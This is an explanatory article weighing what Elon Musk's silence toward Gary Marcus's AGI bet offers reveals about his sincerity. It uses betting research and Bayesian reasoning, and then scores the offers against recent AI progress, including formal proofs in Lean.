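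The clearest test used 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football, but not both. Each predicted 20 football games and the results in 20 contests of the 1988 presidential election. They then ranked sets of three bets that they had rated equally likely to win: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and a lottery. They put the strong subject first in 192 of 345 rankings (56%), although those bets would have won 60% of the time and the lottery 69%. The self-described experts were overconfident, and gave up about 15% of their expected earnings to bet on their own knowledge.

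A last experiment left out probability ratings. Sixty-eight students named a price for bets that paid $15 or nothing. Some bets were on familiar facts, such as the distance from New York to San Francisco, and others were on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. Half the students priced one side of each question and half priced the other, so a bet was worth $7.50 on average. They offered $7.12 for the familiar bets and $5.96 for the unfamiliar ones.

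Heath and Tversky explain this in terms of credit and blame. Someone who knows football can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows nothing about the game gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks ignorant after a bad one.

This makes it harder to excuse AI executives for refusing such bets. They regard AI as their own field, so if they behave like Heath and Tversky's students, they should be unusually willing to bet on it, perhaps too willing. Brundage fits the pattern well, since he bet on AI at long odds but wanted robotics left out, partly because he had followed it less closely.

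Later work partly restores the excuse. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that people dislike vague bets because they compare them with clearer bets or compare themselves with better-informed people. The dislike seems to disappear when people consider a vague bet on its own. A challenge from a well-known expert invites such a comparison. In three experiments, Moore (2010) and his co-authors separated the effect of vagueness from that of confidence in one's own ability and found strong evidence for both. When the vagueness came from chance rather than doubt about their own ability, people preferred a bet with known odds to a vague one on their own ability. Much of what decides the date of AGI is outside any one executive's control, including rival laboratories' results and governments' decisions.

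The students in the 1991 experiments also risked a few dollars at most, with no hostile opponent and no audience. In the first four experiments, they chose among bets they had rated equally likely to win and couldn't decline them all. Heath and Tversky concede that experts who are supposed to know all the facts are probably more embarrassed by failure than novices are. A chief executive who has announced a date without hedging may be in that position.

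### Locked-up money, worthless winnings and gambling

A bet that runs for years can tie up money that would otherwise earn a return. Suppose the stakes of the 2022 bet had sat idle at Long Bets from May 2022 to the end of 2029 while shares returned 5% a year. A dollar invested in shares would have become about $1.45, so an even-money bettor would need to be more than 72% sure of winning, and someone who sincerely believed they had a 70% chance should decline. For a bet made in September 2026 and due at the end of 2027, the threshold is only about 53%. Musk can hardly use this excuse, because a million dollars is little to him and Marcus never asked him to put the money in escrow.

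Winnings may also be worth less if AGI arrives. Musk took a strong form of this view when he told The Economist that money won't matter by 2036, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2025) quotes him from a podcast calling money a "database for labor allocation", which he thinks loses most of its relevance once machines can satisfy all human needs. Someone who believes this would value the money won from a bet on AGI less than the same amount lost. If a dollar after AGI is worth half as much to them, the break-even probability at even money rises from 50% to 67%. If they put the probability of AGI at 70%, they should decline once that dollar is worth less than about 43 cents to them.

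But the dates don't fit Musk's case well. The three bets would have paid out around the beginning of 2026, 2028 and 2030, leaving him years to spend the money before 2036. Bettors can also get round the problem by having the doubter pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky promised to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't done so by 2030. The doubter has to trust the believer to repay, because a believer who had to lock up $200 as security would have no extra money to spend.

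Some people won't gamble whatever the terms. The Qur'an forbids gambling, so a devout Muslim's refusal to bet on AGI would reveal nothing about their forecast. Cowen's worry about a "tax upon ideas" is a secular objection to the supposed duty to bet, not to betting itself. Forecasters who hold such views can say so, and others can easily check whether they have bet before. If Harris's account of the tequila bet is true, Musk has no objection in principle to betting.

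## What silence or refusal says about sincerity

Musk has used the argument that his critics now use against him. In June 2023 the podcaster Joe Rogan offered $100,000 to charity if Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, would debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a leading opponent of vaccines. Hotez didn't take up the offer, and Musk tweeted, "He's afraid of a public debate, because he knows he's wrong." Fortune (2023) also quoted Tom Nichols, a staff writer at The Atlantic, who thought no medical professional should agree to such a debate because it "elevates the conspiracy guy". If Nichols is right, even a scientist who is completely sure of the evidence has a good reason to refuse, so Musk couldn't tell from the refusal what Hotez believed.

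The same problem arises for anyone who concludes from Musk's silence that he doesn't believe his own AGI dates.

### Four explanations for a missing bet

"He won't bet" can describe at least four kinds of speaker:

1. One who doesn't believe the claim. Musk might privately expect superhuman AI in 2035 and say 2027 because it helps his companies.
2. One who believes it less strongly than stated, for instance someone who thinks the chance is 40% and talks as if it were 90%.
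3. One who means something else by it, such as AI that beats each person overall, when the challenger is betting on AI that never loses to anyone at anything.
4. One who believes it and dislikes the bet, because of the terms, the opponent, the publicity or the bother.

Only the first speaker is plainly lying. The second may not be trying to deceive anyone, because people don't always use "confident" to mean that they think something is very likely. *Why the Confident Don't Bet*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, takes this idea from the economist Robin Hanson. "Tom is confident the bus will arrive soon" is about probability, but "Bill's manner is more confident these days" is about Bill's status, and roughly means that he doesn't expect anyone to challenge him and win. A chief executive who announces a date on X may be confident in Bill's way without ever having asked himself whether the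 chance is 60% or 95%.

The economist Scott Sumner is a good example of the fourth kind. Before the 2024 American election he blogged that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. As he recalled on Econlib that December, the betting markets had put those chances at 60 to 65% and 25 to 30%. By his figures, a dollar bet on the popular vote would have returned at least $1.67 on average. He bet nothing, because he didn't think a small win was worth the trouble of opening an account. He might have made up this excuse afterwards, but he had published the forecasts beforehand, and Trump won both the election and the popular vote. It would be odd to conclude from his not betting that he didn't believe his forecasts.

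A missing bet is only weak evidence for any one of these four explanations over the others. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are invented, and the last column is calculated from them. The bottom row describes a speaker who believes the claim and would gladly bet, but might still miss the offer or fail to agree on terms.

| Speaker | Probability before the offer | Chance of no bet | Probability after no bet |
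|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't believe the claim | 30% | 99% | 33% |
| Believes it less strongly than stated | 20% | 95% | 21% |
| Means something else | 15% | 95% | 16% |
| Believes it and dislikes the bet | 25% | 99% | 27% |
| Believes it and would be glad to bet | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The lack of a bet is strong evidence against the bottom row only. All four explanations become slightly more likely, and a liar is still 1.2 times as likely as a sincere person who dislikes the bet.

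A reply can show which of the four explanations applies. Someone who asks for better odds probably believes the claim less strongly than they suggested, and someone who disputes the definition may have meant something else. Alexander's request for a later deadline fitted the dates he had already given, so it was little evidence against his sincerity. Musk has never replied to Marcus, so all four explanations remain possible.

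### How far the suspicion should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the offer, that the speaker is insincere. Let a be the chance that an insincere speaker would fail to bet, and b the chance that a sincere speaker would. After no bet appears, the probability of insincerity should be:

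pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The final suspicion of insincerity depends only on the starting suspicion and the likelihood ratio, a/b, which is the chance that an insincere speaker would ignore the offer divided by the chance that a sincere one would. Suppose a sincere speaker would ignore it 95% of the time and an insincere one 99%. The ratio is about 1.04, and a suspicion of 50% rises to 51%. If the terms are fair and the person often bets, the figures might be 40% and 90%. The ratio is then 2.25, and the same starting suspicion rises to 69%.

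| Situation | Sincere speaker doesn't bet | Insincere speaker doesn't bet | A 50% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous person, hostile challenger | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| Fair terms, person who often bets | 40% | 90% | 69% |
| The same, with a one-in-five chance that they saw the offer | 88% | 98% | 53% |
| Rich promoter who would enjoy the attention | 97% | 95% | 49% |

These inputs are only illustrations, and nobody appears to have measured them for any of the people in the AGI dispute.

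The third row shows why an explicit refusal is usually stronger evidence than silence. A person who never saw the offer can't accept it, however sincere they are. If there is an 80% chance that they missed it, a sincere speaker fails to bet 88% of the time (80% plus 40% of the remaining 20%) and an insincere one 98%. These rates are so close that silence is only weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who replies "no" has certainly seen the offer, so the 69% applies.

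In the last row, the lack of a bet is slight evidence of sincerity. A promoter who privately doubts a forecast might accept a bet for publicity if the stake is trivial to them, while a sincere person might have no interest in a public quarrel. This is probably unusual, but it isn't absurd for someone as rich as Musk.

The conclusion also depends on how suspicious someone was to begin with. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the frequent bettor was insincere should raise that to only 20% after seeing them refuse fair terms. Anyone who says that a refusal "proves" insincerity was probably almost certain of it already.

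An acceptance would have been far more informative than the silence. In the first row, 5% of sincere speakers and 1% of insincere ones accept, so an acceptance would cut a 50% suspicion of insincerity to 17%. Accepting a challenge of this kind can therefore do a lot for a speaker's reputation, but few people accept, and the challenge reveals almost nothing about the rest.

To estimate b for a real person, a judge would ideally list the challenges that person definitely saw, on claims they clearly believed, and count how many they accepted. Few people have such a record, so the next best evidence is how similar people respond, and they seem to refuse routinely. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib wrote that Caplan had proposed clear bets at good odds and found very few takers. Another said it was very hard to get people to bet $10 at ten to one on things they had just called 100% certain. Both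 thought this reflected badly on the people who refused. It may, but if nearly everyone refuses, either nearly everyone is insincere or sincere people often refuse too. In both cases, a refusal does little to distinguish insincere people from sincere ones.

Accepted bets alone also don't show how often sincere optimists accept. Brundage took Marcus's bet on AI at the end of 2027, so they sometimes do, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many others saw a similar offer and did nothing.

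### The 93% market and Musk's silence

In 2024, the prediction market that Marcus cited gave a 93% chance that Musk wouldn't take the bet.

That figure limits how much anyone could learn from the silence. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion afterwards is pa/0.93, where 0.93 is the overall chance of no bet. Even if a were 1, its maximum, meaning that an insincere Musk was certain not to accept, a 50% suspicion would rise only to 54% (0.5/0.93). With that starting suspicion, for the overall chance of no bet to be 93%, a sincere Musk would also have had to turn the bet down at least 86% of the time.

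Someone who was already 90% sure that Musk was insincere could become up to 97% sure. That would cut the chance that he was sincere by more than two-thirds, from 10% to 3%, but most of the person's confidence would still come from what they believed beforehand.

The chance on the day of the offer was presumably a little lower than the market's 93%, because the market opened after Musk had already been silent for a while. If it was 85%, the ceiling for someone who started at 50% would be 59%. It is also unknown how many people traded or for how much. Still, hardly anyone seems to have expected Musk to accept.

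A comparison with 2022 supports the traders. The forecasters whose figures Astral Codex Ten reported that June thought Musk would probably win Marcus's first bet. Marcus said he wouldn't take the second in Musk's place. Musk ignored both. If he was ignoring the bets because he expected to lose, he should have been more willing to take the first. He may not have known about the forecasts, and two offers are not many, but it looks as though he ignores Marcus whatever the terms.

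Repeating the offer adds little evidence. Three silences, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would raise a 50% suspicion only to 53% even if they were independent. They aren't, because whatever made Musk ignore Marcus in 2022, such as disliking him or not reading his posts, probably still applied in 2024 and 2026. Offers from different people on different terms would be a better test, especially if Musk liked one of those people.

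### The bet with Sam Harris

Harris says that he was once in that position. According to his post, quoted in Mediaite's *Sam Harris Says Elon Musk Reneged on $1 Million Bet*, he texted Musk in March 2020 to ask him to walk back a tweet calling the panic over the coronavirus dumb. (Mediaite prints the tweet as "pandemic", but Nolan and Harris's own text both have "panic".) Musk replied that Harris "of all people" should not be concerned. They argued for about two hours before agreeing to bet Musk's $1 million, which would go to charity, against the bottle of tequila.

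Harris thought the terms so unfair to Musk that he offered to raise the threshold from 35,000 cases to 3.5 million. Musk told Harris he had lost his mind and insisted on 35,000.

If this is true, Musk does sometimes bet on his forecasts, and the chance that a sincere Musk would ignore Marcus should come down, but only a bit, because a private bet with a friend is very different from a public one with a critic. Cutting that chance from 95% to 90% would raise a 50% suspicion of insincerity to 52%.

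The story is also evidence that Musk was sincere, which his critics tend to overlook. He said in private what he had said in public, backed it at odds of a thousand to one, and turned down a chance to make his side safer. If he had only been posturing on Twitter, he would have had no reason to do this in a text conversation with a friend. He was very wrong about Covid, but he apparently meant what he said. His case is a reason to be slower to assume that other wild forecasts are lies.

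Musk's failure to answer Harris's text about the result suggests the opposite. Mediaite's headline has Harris saying that Musk "reneged", which is a little stronger than the passages it quotes. They include a sarcastic sum about deaths and cases but no request for payment. But Musk had plainly lost, and if he didn't pay, his bets are poor evidence of what he believes, because someone who doesn't pay when he loses can accept a bet as easily without sincerity as with it. Only a month before Harris's post, Sumner had written that Musk was perhaps the one person he would trust with a large bet, since anyone so famous "would be pressured to pay up". That pressure depends on other people knowing about the bet, and in 2020 Harris was the only other person in the conversation.

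No reply from Musk about the bet has come to light. The remarks about Harris that Futurism lists, including that he is "actually not that smart", are insults and don't deal with the bet. Musk's silence shouldn't be read as an admission, because he ignores a great many accusations, and the argument that makes his silence towards Marcus uninformative applies here too. Harris, a former friend with a grievance, gave his account nearly five years after the event. It is probably true in outline, because its details are specific and Musk could easily have denied them, but a reporter should still attribute it to Harris.

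### Caplan and Hanson against Smith and Cowen

Economists who blog have argued for years about what refusing a bet shows, and Caplan takes the hardest line. In the 2016 post where he called people who don't bet "knaves", he also called intellectuals who refuse tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels and blowhards, and credited Hanson with persuading him of this view. On Econlib (2021) he gave a milder version of the reasoning, that people who refuse to bet "at all" are privately aware of their own ignorance.

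The words "at all" limit Caplan's claim to people who never bet, and on Harris's account Musk isn't one of them. Caplan is also cautious about single bets that do take place. Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows* concedes that most bets, taken one at a time, are only marginally informative about who is right. It says that someone who loses at 1,000 to 1, the odds Harris says Musk gave, may only have been foolish to offer them. Caplan puts much more weight on long records, such as his own 14 wins out of 14 at the time. Given his caution about a bet that somebody made and lost, it would be strange to treat one unanswered offer as a confession.

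The economics blogger Noah Smith uses his own bets in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) to argue that a bet may not show what the bettor believes. The economist Brad DeLong had given him 50-to-1 odds that American inflation would not exceed 5% before late July 2015. Anyone who saw only this bet would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation above about 2%. But he had also taken the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec at 25 to 1. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation was high, Smith would win 50 from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25, and if it stayed low, he would lose one and win one. He couldn't lose overall, so the bets revealed nothing about what he thought inflation would do. He added that people also bet for fun, ego or an excuse to eat pizza.

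Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution (2013) that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". Smith's argument required two partners who disagreed about the odds on the same question, and most personal bets have no second partner. This seems right, and Musk would have struggled to find anyone to take the other side of a bet with Marcus on matching terms. But Smith is still right, more broadly, that a person's reasons for making or avoiding a bet can come from the rest of their life, and an observer usually can't see enough of that life to infer the probability they assign.

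Cowen goes further than Smith. Smith quotes him as saying that portfolios reveal beliefs, while bets reveal "personality traits and public posturing". In July 2013 Cowen compared small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team. He wrote that anyone who wants to know what a person really thinks should look at whom they married, how much money they spend and how they use their time.

Caplan's best reply is in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*. If portfolios revealed beliefs, he argues, Cowen and Smith should be able to tell from a stranger's investments what the stranger thinks about economic policy, and they can't. Most people rarely change their investments, whereas Cowen, according to Caplan, changes his mind a hundred times a day. People consider questions separately, so the way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to press them to bet on it. Caplan calls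 a normal person who refuses to do so "shifty as a weasel".

The argument about compartments is convincing for bets that people accept, since a person who stakes $100 on inflation is probably thinking about inflation. The argument is much weaker for refusals, because someone can refuse without considering the question being bet on, as Sumner did when he decided not to open an account. Caplan also concedes that portfolio theory fits sophisticated investors fairly well, and Musk, whose fortune depends heavily on AI, is very different from the normal person Caplan has in mind.

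Cowen had been arguing against the betting norm for years before he lost a bet with Caplan on unemployment, as Econlib (2009) and his posts of 2013 show, so his doubts are hard to dismiss as sour grapes. After losing, he complained that betting locks people into positions and makes the outcome a matter of status, according to Econlib (2016). One reader there would have taken the complaint more seriously if Cowen had made it before he lost.

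Hanson bases his case on suspicion of people who avoid scrutiny. In *Suspecting Truth-Hiders*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares them to a restaurant that tries to hide something from an inspector. Most people would assume the restaurant did so for its own benefit. He was answering Cowen, who had pointed out that science, journalism and business have long succeeded without personal bets.

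A restaurant that keeps the inspector out of its kitchen stands out, because inspections are routine and most honest restaurants allow them. Musk's case is different, because most honest people have never bet on their beliefs, and few would let a declared critic act as inspector. In Bayes' rule, b is therefore low for restaurants and high for pundits. Cowen's point about science is only partial evidence that b is high, because nobody ever challenged most of those scientists to bet.

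Hanson explains why honest people hold back from betting. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?*, on Overcoming Bias, he accepts that, all else equal, people bet more on what they believe more strongly. But he says that offering a bet can look like picking a fight, caring too much about the subject, spending on impulse or wanting money. It can also look like an attempt to use wealth to win an argument, which would be awkward for the richest man in the world. Hanson admits that he was slow to see this, probably because he advocated betting.

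Much of the disagreement is therefore about how common betting is. If every serious commentator were expected to bet, as Caplan and Hanson want, sincere people would accept fair offers most of the time, and the table's 69% would be roughly right for a refusal. If almost nobody bets, the 51% in the first row is closer.

In *Some points on betting*, the economist Dourado takes a middle position that seems about right. He accepts that people may have reasons not to add to their existing risks, but thinks the expected profit from a good bet should often outweigh those reasons, so a refusal still carries some information. He also makes an allowance for fame, since he was himself "frequently bombarded" with belligerent or odd challenges and Cowen had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers. Musk has vastly more followers than either, so the allowance for him should be correspondingly larger.

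### Better evidence of what a forecaster believes

Musk has also judged other people's sincerity by their investments. In a leaked 2022 text exchange, which he confirmed was authentic, he asked Bill Gates whether he was still betting that Tesla's share price would fall. When Gates said he was, Musk replied that he could not take Gates's philanthropy on climate change seriously, according to Fortune (2022). Gates later told the BBC that the investment had nothing to do with his climate work. Both could be right about the facts, since someone can want electric cars to succeed and think that one maker's shares cost too much.

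Musk's investments suggest that he believes AI will be enormously important, but they would make sense whether he expected superhuman AI in 2027 or 2035. Caplan also noted in a 2021 post that if the market already agrees with a forecast, even a sincere forecaster has no reason to buy more shares.

To test whether someone sincerely believes a date, a judge needs a decision of theirs that would be a mistake if the date were wrong by several years. Borrowing heavily on short terms to build data centres, when the loans could be repaid only if AGI came early, would be good evidence of a sincere belief in a 2027 date. Signing a ten-year contract for human customer support would be evidence against it.

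Hiring works the same way. A company whose boss expects AI to be superhuman at everything digital within 16 months has little reason to train junior accountants or start a software project that needs five years of human work. If Musk's companies were doing those things with his approval, that would be stronger evidence that he doesn't believe the forecast than any unanswered bet. Recruiting AI researchers wouldn't be such evidence, because people are still needed to build the AI. Job cuts wouldn't prove sincerity either, since companies make them to save money. The most useful records would be internal plans for 2028 and 2029 that Musk approved, because they show what he expects the company to need.

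Repeated postponement is easier to document, and it is good evidence about accuracy. In April 2024 Musk's date was about 21 months away, and in August 2026 it was 16 months away. The date moved 24 months later over those 29 months. The two claims were not identical, but in both he predicted a dramatic result within two years.

Whether this shows insincerity is less clear, because a promoter and an incurable optimist would both keep moving the date. Musk is just as bold about deadlines on other subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* reports his early 2026 prediction that within 36 months space would be by far the cheapest place to put AI. Manifold traders put the chance at 19%. This habit, which also fits the Covid episode, makes it more likely that he believes each claim less firmly than he states it, or that he doesn't think in probabilities at all.

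How he responds to a missed date would help tell the two apart. An honest forecaster who was wrong about the end of 2025 should be able to explain what went slower than expected and why the new date allows for it. Musk went from "my guess" and "probably" in 2024 to an unhedged "will" in 2026. Progress in AI could justify some of that extra confidence, so a reporter with one question for him would learn more by asking about the missed date than about Marcus's million-dollar offer.

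Private statements are the best evidence of whether a public claim is sincere, if they date from about the same time and concern the same thing. An email in which Musk told a colleague to plan for 2032, sent in the week he posted about 2027, would nearly prove that the post was insincere. If he had told the colleague to plan for 2027, that would remove most of the suspicion that he was lying, though he might still be wrong. Lawsuits sometimes make such messages public, and the exchanges with Gates and Harris show that they can become public in other ways. No private message from Musk that contradicts one of his public AGI dates appears to have been made public.

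Company filings are a weaker source. Executives have a reason to be accurate because they face penalties for misleading investors, but lawyers fill the documents with warnings that products may arrive late or never. A standard warning doesn't show that Musk privately doubts his date. A specific internal schedule, disclosed in a filing or in court, would be much better evidence, especially if he wrote it before anyone challenged him.

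## Scoring the bets as if they had been accepted

Musk's predictions will turn out true or false whatever he believed, so readers can work out who would have won the bets Marcus offered. One deadline has passed, another is about a year away, and the deadline for the earliest offer is two or three years away.

### Rules for scoring a bet that nobody made

The terms have to stay as they were on the day of the offer. Marcus's 2022 letter therefore needs two scores, one for the original wording and one with the single-system rule he added in June 2024. Details he later worked out with Brundage don't belong in either score.

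Only what AI could do by the deadline counts. Evidence published later is acceptable if it shows what AI could do by then. For example, a laboratory might obtain a result in December, before a year-end deadline, and not publish it until March.

A task that nobody has tested is undecided rather than failed. But the bet must have a winner when it ends, and under the 2022 terms Musk wins only if AI beats at least three of the five predictions. Otherwise Marcus wins, so a task that is still undecided at the end helps him.

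Anyone scoring the bets should also name the judge. Marcus's offers to Musk did not name one, so any verdict is a guess about what a neutral panel would decide. Marcus might decide differently, which matters because he has already published a view on most of the tasks.

### The 2022 offer: proofs

The best evidence for Musk comes from the task of turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify, which Marcus put last because he considered it the task needing the most expertise.

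In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, the job took 11 days and 13 million lines, and the only mathematical help was an occasional instruction about what to do next. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do the same job.

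The company Axiom Math then took on something much longer, the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days as they formalized the proof. Nine days after publishing that, the company released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

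Whether this is enough depends on what "arbitrary" means. If it means every published proof, nobody could pass, because some published proofs are wrong. A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised this problem in 2022, and the classification has a good example. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the published proof of a key step was wrong, although the theorem is true. That was the most substantial of 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that Axiom had to resolve. A fair judge would surely accept a system that converts sound proofs and repairs or reports broken ones.

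A more sensible reading is that the AI should nearly always succeed on papers that somebody else picks. Nobody appears to have run that test. Anthropic and Axiom chose their own targets and could keep trying until they succeeded. Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project, and the agents finished only after they moved to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which. Buzzard called the result "a big step towards" automatic formalization of the modern literature, so he evidently thought more work remained.

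A standard of "nearly always" can be demanding. In Marcus and Brundage's version of the task, an AI must succeed on all 20 papers to pass. An AI that succeeds on 95% of papers has only a 36% chance of passing (0.95²⁰), and an AI would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the original author meant. A trusted formal statement already existed for Fermat's Last Theorem, but there usually isn't one for a paper chosen at random, so the judges would need mathematicians to read the translations.

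Even so, most research papers are far shorter than a 15,000-page proof. It would be very surprising if AI couldn't pass a reasonable version of this task by 2029.

### The 2022 offer: novels, films, code and cooking

The evidence on novels and films is thinner, because nobody seems to have published a test on Marcus's terms. A good test would use a new novel, so that the model couldn't repeat what people had already written about it. In 2022 Google's LaMDA chatbot discussed *Les Misérables*, and a reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that its answer fitted the musical better than the book. LaMDA described Fantine as the victim of a cruel supervisor, but in the book she gets fifty francs and accepts her dismissal as just. LaMDA had probably picked up what people write about the story. Alexander took Marcus to mean a novel that no human had yet discussed.

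Musk could lose the novel task because of the word "reliably". A model that answers 98% of questions correctly has only a 13% chance of answering 100 without a mistake, but careful human readers make mistakes too. Marcus defined AGI by reliability comparable to a human's, so the fair comparison is with people who have just read the same book. A neutral panel using that standard would probably pass the best current models on novels. A pass on films is a little less certain, because the AI also has to connect what it sees with what it hears.

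Forecasters have long thought it nearly certain that AI will manage both tasks. In December 2024, the 402 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* gave a 99% chance of success before 2030, and the film question was also at 99%. Play-money traders in *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* put the chance at 96% the following April. That market's creator noted that "in 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year, and chose the end. Musk would want the same reading because it gives him 12 more months.

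Whether AI has passed the coding task depends on what "bug-free" means. The programmer Simon Willison describes a web browser that one AI agent, directed by a skilled engineer, wrote in three days. It had 20,000 lines, twice what Marcus asked for, and displayed Willison's blog correctly except for a missing image, apparently because of an intermittent bug. The browser narrowly fails Marcus's terms because it had a visible bug and an expert gave the instructions.

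If a single bug means failure, the task may be impossible, as readers complained in 2022. The creator of the play-money market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* called the requirement "silly" and "untestable" and replaced it with a looser one. Traders put the looser version at 80% in July 2025. Metaculus had its own version at 95% that September, according to the related questions listed beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023).

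Musk could also argue that the Fermat proof counts as bug-free code, which Marcus probably didn't foresee. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language, and a computer has checked it against an exact specification. That makes it closer to "bug-free" than almost any commercial software. But a judge probably wouldn't let one achievement count for two tasks, and a proof isn't the kind of program that a non-expert asks for.

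Cooking is the task that Musk is most likely to lose. Metaculus' question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* stood at 26% in July 2025. Its criteria, which the Manifold market *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* copies, require a robot to prepare at least 20 non-trivial dishes in at least three kitchens it has never seen, with a failure rate of no more than 1%. Twenty dishes are too few to test that rate, because a robot that ruins one dish in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 dishes without a failure, so few human cooks could prove that they meet the standard. Marcus asked only for a "competent cook", which is an easier standard, but he also wrote "arbitrary kitchen", which covers far more than three.

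The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no deployed humanoid robot was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. A robot cook needn't be humanoid, but nobody seems to have demonstrated a non-humanoid one that can work in an arbitrary kitchen.

| Task | Forecast for success before 2030 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% (December 2024) | Undecided, likely to pass |
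| Novel | 99% (December 2024) | Undecided, probably passes already |
| Cooking | 26% (July 2025) | Not passed |
| 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 95% (September 2025) | Undecided, depends on "bug-free" |
| Arbitrary proofs | 90% (December 2024) | Very likely to pass on a reasonable reading |

### Who is ahead in the 2022 bet

In June 2022 Alexander took the Metaculus forecasts to mean that Musk would probably win. By January 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of managing at least three tasks before 2030. These forecasts predate the mathematical results of 2026, so forecasters would probably be more confident now, at least about proofs.

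If the five tasks were independent, the forecasts in the table would give Musk a 99.4% chance of at least three, rather than 96%. But a strict judge could fail AI on novels, films and code for the same reason, that it still makes occasional mistakes. Failure on one task therefore makes failure on the others more likely, which lowers Musk's chance. In deBoer's bet, the same kind of connection also helped the sceptic, by making it more likely that all his conditions would hold.

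The single-system rule makes the bet harder, but perhaps not much. Musk doesn't need a system that can control a robot or understand films, since novels, code and proofs all consist of text, and one general-purpose model could handle all three. The model that proved Fermat's Last Theorem was general-purpose, but it worked as dozens of agents on a specially designed platform, so Marcus could argue that this was a machine built for one job. Musk could answer that mathematicians use computers and colleagues too. The letter doesn't specify how much equipment a single system may have.

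Musk therefore looks likely to win the 2022 bet under either version, though this is less certain under the second. Marcus would have the best chance of winning if the panel took "reliably" and "bug-free" literally.

### The 2024 offer: Musk's claim at the end of 2025

Marcus would have won the second bet. Both AI Forecast Ledger and the review *2025 in AI predictions* grade Musk's guess about the end of 2025 as missed or mostly false.

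Evidence from that year supports them. In July 2025 the best AI systems scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while a few teenagers got full marks. That result came five months before the deadline, so it can't settle the bet on its own, but it shows that some people were still ahead in a field where AI was unusually strong. In September traders gave AI a 28% chance of solving more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks that year, according to the related markets listed beside Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

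On Marcus's strict reading, a single counterexample was enough for him to win, and there were plenty of candidates, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The looser reading, that AI would be better overall than each person, is harder to score because there is no agreed way to add up a person's abilities. A system that could win a gold medal in mathematics but then invent a fact in an obituary was better than most people in one respect and worse in another. Musk's supporters could have made a case, but without an agreed test, a panel would probably have ruled against him because his claim was so large.

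Allowing for the word "around" doesn't make his prediction correct either. In August 2026, eight months after the deadline, he was still predicting superhuman performance at everything digital for the end of 2027. This shows that he didn't think AI had already met the strict reading of his earlier claim. It isn't quite an admission that he had been wrong, since the new claim is stronger than the loose reading of the old one.

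### The 2026 offer and Marcus's count of zero

The third bet is open until the end of 2027, and nobody can score it properly without the terms. Held to his literal words, "anything digital" at "a superhuman level", Musk would lose if AI were only as good as people at even one digital task. That favours Marcus, although the progress in mathematics makes the claim less absurd than it would have been a few years ago.

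Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio held for Musk's 16 months, his prediction would come true between the end of 2027 and August 2030. This stretches Todd's rule a long way, and Musk's record on dates is worse than that of many of his rivals, but it suggests that he might be late without being wildly wrong.

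Marcus is much more dismissive. On September 2, 2026, he wrote that of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". His estimate also bears on the 2022 offer, because the Brundage list includes versions of that offer's film, novel, code and proof tasks.

Marcus's count of proofs was out of date within weeks. Claude had finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on August 17, but Anthropic didn't publish it until later in September, so Marcus can't be blamed for leaving it out. Axiom's results came in October and November. Together, these results make it hard to argue that AI can't do the task.

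The Brundage bet's limits of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task are unlikely to change that. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens (the pieces of text that models generate), which would cost $300,000 at an illustrative $50 per million, plus the cost of the text the agents read. Axiom's project took 24 days, so three people working on it full time would have used up the ten person-weeks. But both jobs were far bigger than the 20 ordinary papers the bet calls for.

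The discovery task is harder to judge. Anthropic notes that AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, has produced new mathematics. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether it counts as science. They would also have to decide whether people contributed too much to meet the task's requirement of "little or no human involvement".

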